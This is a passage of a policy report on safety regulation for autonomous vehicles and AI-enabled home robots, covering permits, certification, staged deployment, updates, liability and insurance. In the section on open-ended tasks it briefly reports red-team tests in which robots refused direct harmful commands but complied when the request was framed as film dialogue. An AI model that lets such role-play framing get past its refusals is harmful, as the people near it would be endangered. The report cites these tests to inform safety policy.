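The second form, a Global Technical Regulation, is meant for a wider group that includes the United States and China. A government that votes for it must consider adopting it into national law but can decide not to. Each government also chooses who checks compliance. The American representative said in January that the United States would publish the draft for public comment. If the United States adopted the rules under its present system, manufacturers would certify their own compliance, while in Germany a government authority would have to approve the same safety case. China is writing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

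### California's permits

California requires evidence of safety even though manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out test phases of 500,000 miles each for heavy vehicles, in addition to the two 50,000-mile phases for light ones. The more important addition in April 2026 was a compulsory safety case.

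The safety case must address at least 14 topics, and Covington explains that the DMV will evaluate its substance, with help from outside experts if needed. Some companies objected that this goes further than UL 4600, but the DMV kept the requirement. A company must also show that it could pay damages, for example through insurance. This addresses the problem in Shavell's model of firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

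The California DMV may not see all the evidence behind a safety case. It asks companies to describe how the evidence supports the case, because the full material may be highly technical and very long. It also lets companies choose which standards to follow, as long as they explain their choice. This keeps the review manageable for a department with limited technical staff. But a summary can leave out the most important fact, as the DMV learned when Cruise showed officials a video that ended before its car dragged a pedestrian.

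The DMV must be satisfied that a car poses no "unreasonable risk" before it grants a deployment permit. According to Covington, the rules don't define the term. The lack of a definition lets officials respond to unforeseen dangers, but a new company can't tell in advance how much evidence will be enough. The DMV could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its reasons for each decision.

Seven kinds of change require a modified permit, with more test miles and additions to the safety case. Covington's examples include changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. For driverless tests, the DMV calls the form an "Operational Parameters Modification Application", which suggests that the rule mainly covers where, when and how the cars operate. A company that retrains its driving model but keeps to the same streets and hours may not need a modified permit, even though the retrained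 model could drive differently.

After granting a permit, the DMV can revoke it or limit the company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. In November it used such a limit to take Waymo off the freeways without stopping its service on city streets. Since July, police officers have been able to send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

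Critics may still overturn the new rules. Covington reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, have promised to sue, and that some state and federal politicians want to reverse the rules.

### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The minister must judge this using a published statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim also covers any deaths that result from extra travel.

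A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle and make sure it continues to pass the test, including after software updates. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give officials false safety information or to withhold information they need, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small-scale taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026. The Act covers only road vehicles, so it would not apply to a humanoid robot in a British home.

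The table compares the main regimes and lists the SELF DRIVE Act as a proposal. Several of the other rules do not apply yet.

| Regime | Who decides | Evidence before use | Updates | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US home robots | Manufacturer | None specific to robots | No review | CPSC can order a recall after a hearing |
| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | Manufacturer | Safety case sent to NHTSA | Depends on the final text | NHTSA can order recalls under existing law |
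| EU machinery, most robots | Manufacturer | Risk assessment and technical documents | New assessment only after a substantial, unplanned change | National authorities can require a withdrawal or recall, even of a product that meets the rules |
| EU machinery, self-evolving safety functions | Notified body | Independent assessment of the safety system | Maker reports changes that could affect compliance | As for other EU machinery |
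| UN Regulation | National approval authority | Audited safety management system, safety case and tests | Authority reviews changes that affect the approval | Authority can withdraw approval |
| California | DMV | Safety case and, for light vehicles, 100,000 test miles in total | New evidence after seven kinds of change | DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (planned for 2027) | Transport secretary | Evidence that the vehicle can drive safely and legally | Company must keep the vehicle up to the test | Minister can suspend or withdraw authorisation |

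## How could safety be made a condition of use for AI-enabled robots?

Under existing law, the maker of a home robot usually judges its safety alone. Researchers have proposed several ways to involve someone else, mostly by certifying robots before sale or by allowing their use in stages. All these proposals raise the same practical questions, such as what injury rate to allow and what to do when the maker retrains the model.

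### What researchers have proposed

Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to test and certify AI-enabled robots before public use. Each robot would have a model card, a document describing how the maker trained it, how it scored on safety tests and where it may operate. Governments could make it illegal to use the robot anywhere else. Riskier robots would face more tests, so a driverless limousine would need more than a toy. A stricter version would allow only robots with quantitative proof of safety. Researchers are investigating such proofs with ARIA, a British funding agency. The stricter version would effectively ban home robots for now, because nobody can define mathematically everything that counts as harm.

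In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND report, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry mainly that an attacker could hijack large numbers of robots and turn them against people with one malicious software update. Their most useful idea for preventing ordinary accidents is "least functionality", a principle from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the sensors, strength and computing power that its job needs, and the maker should have to justify anything more. They admit that few such limits, if any, come without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful.

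Vermeer and colleagues also list a possible ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) in the software that controls mobile robots. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because robot makers already use general-purpose models as planners, and there is no agreed test for when a model has become too general.

Other proposals would admit robots in stages. Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, describes a scheme published in the journal npj Health Systems, with safety checks throughout a robot's life. It would require encryption, access controls and activity logs, and testers would try to trick the robot's model with misleading text, images and sounds. *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* proposes that nursing robots be trained in simulation, guided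 by nurses, and validated before any contact with patients. Both schemes are conceptual, so neither provides evidence that gates reduce injuries. But hospitals do not yet routinely use robots with substantial independent clinical roles, so they could adopt such gates without withdrawing anything.

In a supervised trial, a regulator lets a company operate in return for information. Perlo and colleagues suggest extending AV STEP, a proposed US programme for driverless cars, to other robots. Approved makers would describe the simulations they used, the conditions they designed the car for and how people oversee it. California's permit stages already work in a similar way. It is unclear which US agency would run a programme for other robots.

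### Setting a limit without a human benchmark

If a robot takes over a job that already causes injuries, such as lifting patients, a hospital can use its own injury records as a benchmark. Most household chores have no such records, so the regulator would have to choose an acceptable injury rate.

With a limit such as one serious injury per million hours, the maker knows in advance how much evidence it needs, but the choice of number is political. An alternative is the British nuclear standard, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. This standard doesn't require a set injury rate, and it becomes stricter as protective equipment gets cheaper. However, assessors may disagree about what it requires, and a new company can't predict what they will decide. A regulator could use both, with a fixed limit for every robot and a duty to reduce risk further where that is cheap.

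One overall safety score would be a mistake, because a robot can have a high average and still be unsafe at one task. A robot that passes 99% of its tests in each of nine areas but only 50% of those on handling medicines would average 94% across the ten areas. *From 5G smart hospitals to 6G-enabled learning hospitals* recommends separate decisions for different kinds of risk, with stricter control where failure has worse consequences.

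### Choosing the assessor

Perlo and colleagues doubt that today's consumer-safety laboratories could assess AI-enabled robots, because those laboratories test components such as materials and locks. They suggest a national testing laboratory, perhaps within a government AI safety institute, or private assessors. A national laboratory would not depend on makers for business, but it would have to compete with them for engineers and might develop a long queue. Private assessors could expand faster, but if makers choose and pay them, the most lenient may get the most work.

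An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

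A robot regulator could copy all three measures, but rechecking would be harder. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney but can't repeat a month of a robot's operation to check whether it hit anyone, so the assessor would need the raw recordings. Vermeer and colleagues also warn that inspections may not keep up with the number of robots. They want a dedicated institution to oversee robots, as the FAA does for aircraft.

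### Handling updates

Liu (2026) points out in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that when many robots share a model, a change to it can spread through several industries before their regulators respond. The company that controls the model may also be far from the homes and workplaces where its mistakes hurt people.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest allowing robots to install updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. An update would then never change a robot's behaviour while it was carrying a hot pan, and an attacker would find it harder to install malicious software. But the rule would not show whether the new version is more dangerous than the old one.

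To check whether an update is safe, the maker could run a fixed set of tests agreed in advance, then try the update on part of the fleet. A hundred robots working eight hours a day for 30 days would provide 24,000 hours of use. If the new version injures someone on average once every 20,000 hours, there is a 70% chance of at least one injury during the trial. If it injures someone once every 200,000 hours, the chance falls to 11%. The maker should therefore also compare the old and new versions on more frequent events, such as near misses and interventions by the runtime monitor.

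Urgent security repairs can't wait 30 days, so the rule would need an exception for them, and the maker should be able to restore the previous version quickly. The regulator should keep a copy of each version. Perlo and colleagues note that China has announced rules on remote updates for automated cars, partly because an update can conceal a defect.

### Approving a robot with open-ended tasks

The simplest approach is to approve a list of tasks and require the robot to refuse everything else, but learned models don't refuse reliably. Barez describes tests in which AI-controlled robots rejected direct commands such as "hit that person" but accepted dangerous requests presented as dialogue for a film. In one test, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for a bomb.

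Approved tasks can also combine in dangerous ways. Opening a cupboard and carrying a bottle are each harmless, but a robot that can do both could bring bleach to a child. A robot with only 20 skills can perform 6,840 sequences of three different skills, far more than an assessor could test in every kind of home.

Approval could instead exclude types of hazard, such as flames, hot liquids, blades, medicines and lifting people. The maker could enforce some of these exclusions physically, following the least-functionality principle. An arm that can lift only 3 kilograms cannot pick up a toddler, whatever instructions it receives. It could still carry bleach, so the robot would also need to recognise dangerous objects, which it would sometimes get wrong. Vermeer and colleagues warn that companies may obey the wording of a restriction while defeating its purpose. For example, a maker barred from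 selling a "cooking" robot might sell a "kitchen assistant". The regulator could remove an exclusion once the maker had enough evidence.

### Keeping the cost bearable for small firms

A $2 million assessment would add $20 to the cost of each robot if the maker sells 100,000, but $20,000 if it sells 100. Exempting small firms would remove this cost but leave a worse problem, because their robots can be just as dangerous and the firms are less able to compensate victims.

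It would be better to require more evidence as the number of robots in use grows. A start-up with 50 supervised robots would then need much less evidence than a company selling 50,000. Small firms could also buy a braking system and runtime monitor that an assessor had already approved, and show only that they had fitted them correctly. But a flaw in a widely used braking system or monitor would affect every robot that relied on it.

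### Deciding when to withdraw a robot

Regulators need to know about injuries caused by robots in order to stop dangerous ones from being used. Since 11 September 2026, companies selling digital products in the EU have had to report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A robot law could set the same deadlines for reporting injuries.

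The regulator also needs to decide which events should stop a fleet. Suppose the limit is one serious injury per million hours and a fleet has just completed its first million. Even if the robots are twice as safe as required, there is a 39% chance that they have seriously injured someone. A rule that permanently withdrew robots after one injury would remove many that meet the limit. If the rule required two injuries, the chance of withdrawing this fleet would fall to 9%, while a fleet five times as dangerous as the limit would still have a 96% chance of being withdrawn. But the regulator would not withdraw a dangerous fleet until a second person had been hurt. As a compromise, it could pause the fleet after the first injury until the maker had explained the cause, and end the approval after a second.

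Strict rules of this kind give makers a reason to hide injuries, so the regulator should receive the recordings directly. It should also have to act on them. Liu, who is mainly concerned with robots' effects on work, counts a government response as substantive only if it goes beyond a public statement and includes a concrete step, such as changing an enforceable duty or starting a formal review.

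Stopping a fleet of robots can itself be dangerous. Vermeer and colleagues recommend that a malfunctioning robot first avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe place to await repair. A person who relies on a robot to get out of bed would need human help the same day it was stopped, so the maker should have to arrange that help before the robot is approved.

### Could liability and insurance do the job?

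Supporters of deploying first would leave much of this to courts and insurers. Shavell identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. The table applies them to a home robot.

| Factor | Liability works better when | Home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The firm understands the risk better than the regulator | The maker knows its model better, but neither knows how often rare injuries will happen |
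| Ability to pay | The firm can afford the harm it causes | Many start-ups could not |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know what hurt them and who is responsible | Likely after a crushed hand, less likely after mild food poisoning |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so there are few cases | Few cases at first, but they would be technical and expensive |

The last factor is less favourable to liability than it may seem. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Courts can compensate for a low chance of lawsuits by raising damages. If only one victim in four sues, quadrupling the damages restores the firm's incentive to take care. But for a $3 million injury, the firm would owe $12 million, which would bankrupt a start-up with $10 million in assets.

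The type of liability also affects how many robots a company sells. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing, even if its product hurts people. Suppose each robot earns its maker $500 a year and causes an average of $800 a year in injuries despite reasonable care. The maker would keep selling it, although the injuries cost more than the robot earns. Under strict liability, the maker pays whether or not it was careless, so it would lose $300 a year on each robot and have to make the robot safer or stop selling it. This calculation leaves out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay.

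The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), imposes something close to strict liability and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show carelessness. Software counts as a product, so the supplier of a robot's model can be liable along with the robot's maker. A maker can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after sale, but not if it controls the software and the defect came from an update or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety.

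The directive also makes a learned policy's faults easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume one if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, although the maker can try to rebut this. Clear safety rules would therefore strengthen liability. If the law set a force limit for home robots, for example, a victim could have a defect presumed by showing that the robot's arm exceeded the limit, without explaining what went wrong inside a neural network.

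Bad rules could weaken makers' liability, because the directive doesn't hold them liable for a defect that results from obeying the law. If a rule required humanoids to cut their power in an emergency and one fell on a child, the family might get nothing from the maker. Makers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. They may try this defence whenever a learned policy does something unexpected, though it would be harder to sustain once other robots had shown the same fault. EU countries may set up schemes to compensate victims when a maker is bankrupt, but they don't have to.

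Each EU country must put the directive into its own law, and many were running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review, found that less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts. The rules will also vary by country. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products.

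The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for someone injured by a robot, because the AI Act is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it.

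Insurance can make liability work better if the insurer can see how careful the maker is. Shavell shows that the insurer will then charge a premium equal to the expected harm, so the maker saves money by being as careful as society would want. If the insurer can't see how careful the maker is, full cover would remove much of the maker's reason to prevent accidents, so insurers typically cover only part of the loss.

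Ordinary insurance policies don't usually cover the risks of humanoid robots (PYMNTS, *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, 2026), but insurers have begun to sell special ones. In Japan, a Tokio Marine company planned to offer businesses cover from November 2026 for repairs and for damages owed to other people (이, *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*, 2026). Another Tokio Marine company and the broker Adrian Flux are launching what they call the UK's first household policy for a domestic humanoid (O’Hanlon, *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*, 2026). That policy covers theft, damage, liability and malfunctions (Beinsure, *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance*, 2026).

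The household pays for this kind of policy, so the robot's maker has little reason to change anything unless the insurer charges more for dangerous models. That would require injury records for each model, which hardly exist yet. The insurer also has to establish what went wrong. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026), the head of the monitoring company Upstream explains that a hacked robot, a faulty one and a badly configured one can all cause the same damage, but different policies may have to cover it. He sells monitoring, but he is right that insurers need detailed logs. EU machinery rules will help by requiring makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year.

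Many writers therefore want both safety rules and liability. Perlo and colleagues recommend certification along with clearer liability, and Vermeer and colleagues include liability among the legal tools that would support their design and security rules. Requiring a safety assessment before use can prevent injuries that a small company could never afford to compensate. Liability gives the company a reason to fix faults that the assessor missed and to do more than the rules require.

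### An illustration of a home robot in four stages

The following example is imaginary, and a regulator could choose different numbers. The robot has wheels and one arm that can lift 3 kilograms. It tidies rooms and carries laundry for four hours a day. The limit is one serious injury per million hours.

| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed to enter | Robots | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
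| 1. Attended | Volunteers' homes, with a technician in the room | Independent tests of the brakes and force limits, and 3,000 staged hazards without a dangerous action | 50 | Any injury, or a failure of the brakes or force limits |
| 2. Watched remotely | Any home that agrees, with one remote operator per robot | 20,000 hours in stage 1 without an injury | 500 | Any serious injury, or a robot that keeps moving after losing contact with its operator |
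| 3. Unwatched | The same jobs without an operator | 200,000 hours in stage 2 without a serious injury, and a review of every operator intervention | 5,000 | A pause after one serious injury until the assessor accepts the explanation, and an end to the stage after two |
| 4. General sale | The same jobs, with any new type of job starting at stage 1 | 3 million hours in stage 3 without a serious injury, or 4.7 million with one | No fixed limit, but the fleet may at most double every six months | Evidence that serious injuries exceed the limit |

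The first three stages take at least 100, 100 and 150 days, respectively. The staged hazards, such as a child lying in the robot's path, support a claim that the robot acts dangerously in fewer than one in 1,000 such situations.

The stop conditions are essential because each stage provides only weak evidence about the next. Even after 20,000 hours without an injury, the true rate could still be one serious injury every 6,700 hours. At that rate, 500 robots would cause their first serious injury after about three days. The scheme keeps the harm small only if the maker learns of that injury and stops the other robots at once.

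A deployment-first critic would object to the delay and cost. The maker must wait almost a year before general sale, while competitors in other countries may already be selling. If remote operators cost $20 an hour, stage 2 alone costs $4 million in wages. The maker also can't change the policy much during stage 3, because hours from very different versions can't be combined, so customers would wait longer for improvements, including safer versions. Even a robot twice as safe as required would probably cause a serious injury during stage 3, so the scheme would probably interrupt a good product. The maker could reduce some of the delay by testing its next version in stages 1 and 2 while the current one is in stage 3.

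A safety-first critic would point out that stage 3 removes the operators and multiplies the fleet by ten at the same time. The good record from stage 2 may be due to the operators, so the assessor has to examine each intervention and determine what the robot would have done alone. It would be safer to remove the operators from a few dozen robots first. Visitors and children also face risks they never agreed to.

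The same critic could object that the limit is too generous for general sale. If a million homes had robots that only just met it, the robots would seriously injure about four people a day. The regulator could respond by tightening the limit as the fleet grows, because a larger fleet completes the hours needed to test a stricter limit sooner. Showing a rate below one serious injury per 10 million hours, for example, takes about 30 million hours without a serious injury. The 5,000 robots in stage 3 would need about four years to complete those hours, while a million robots would need eight days.
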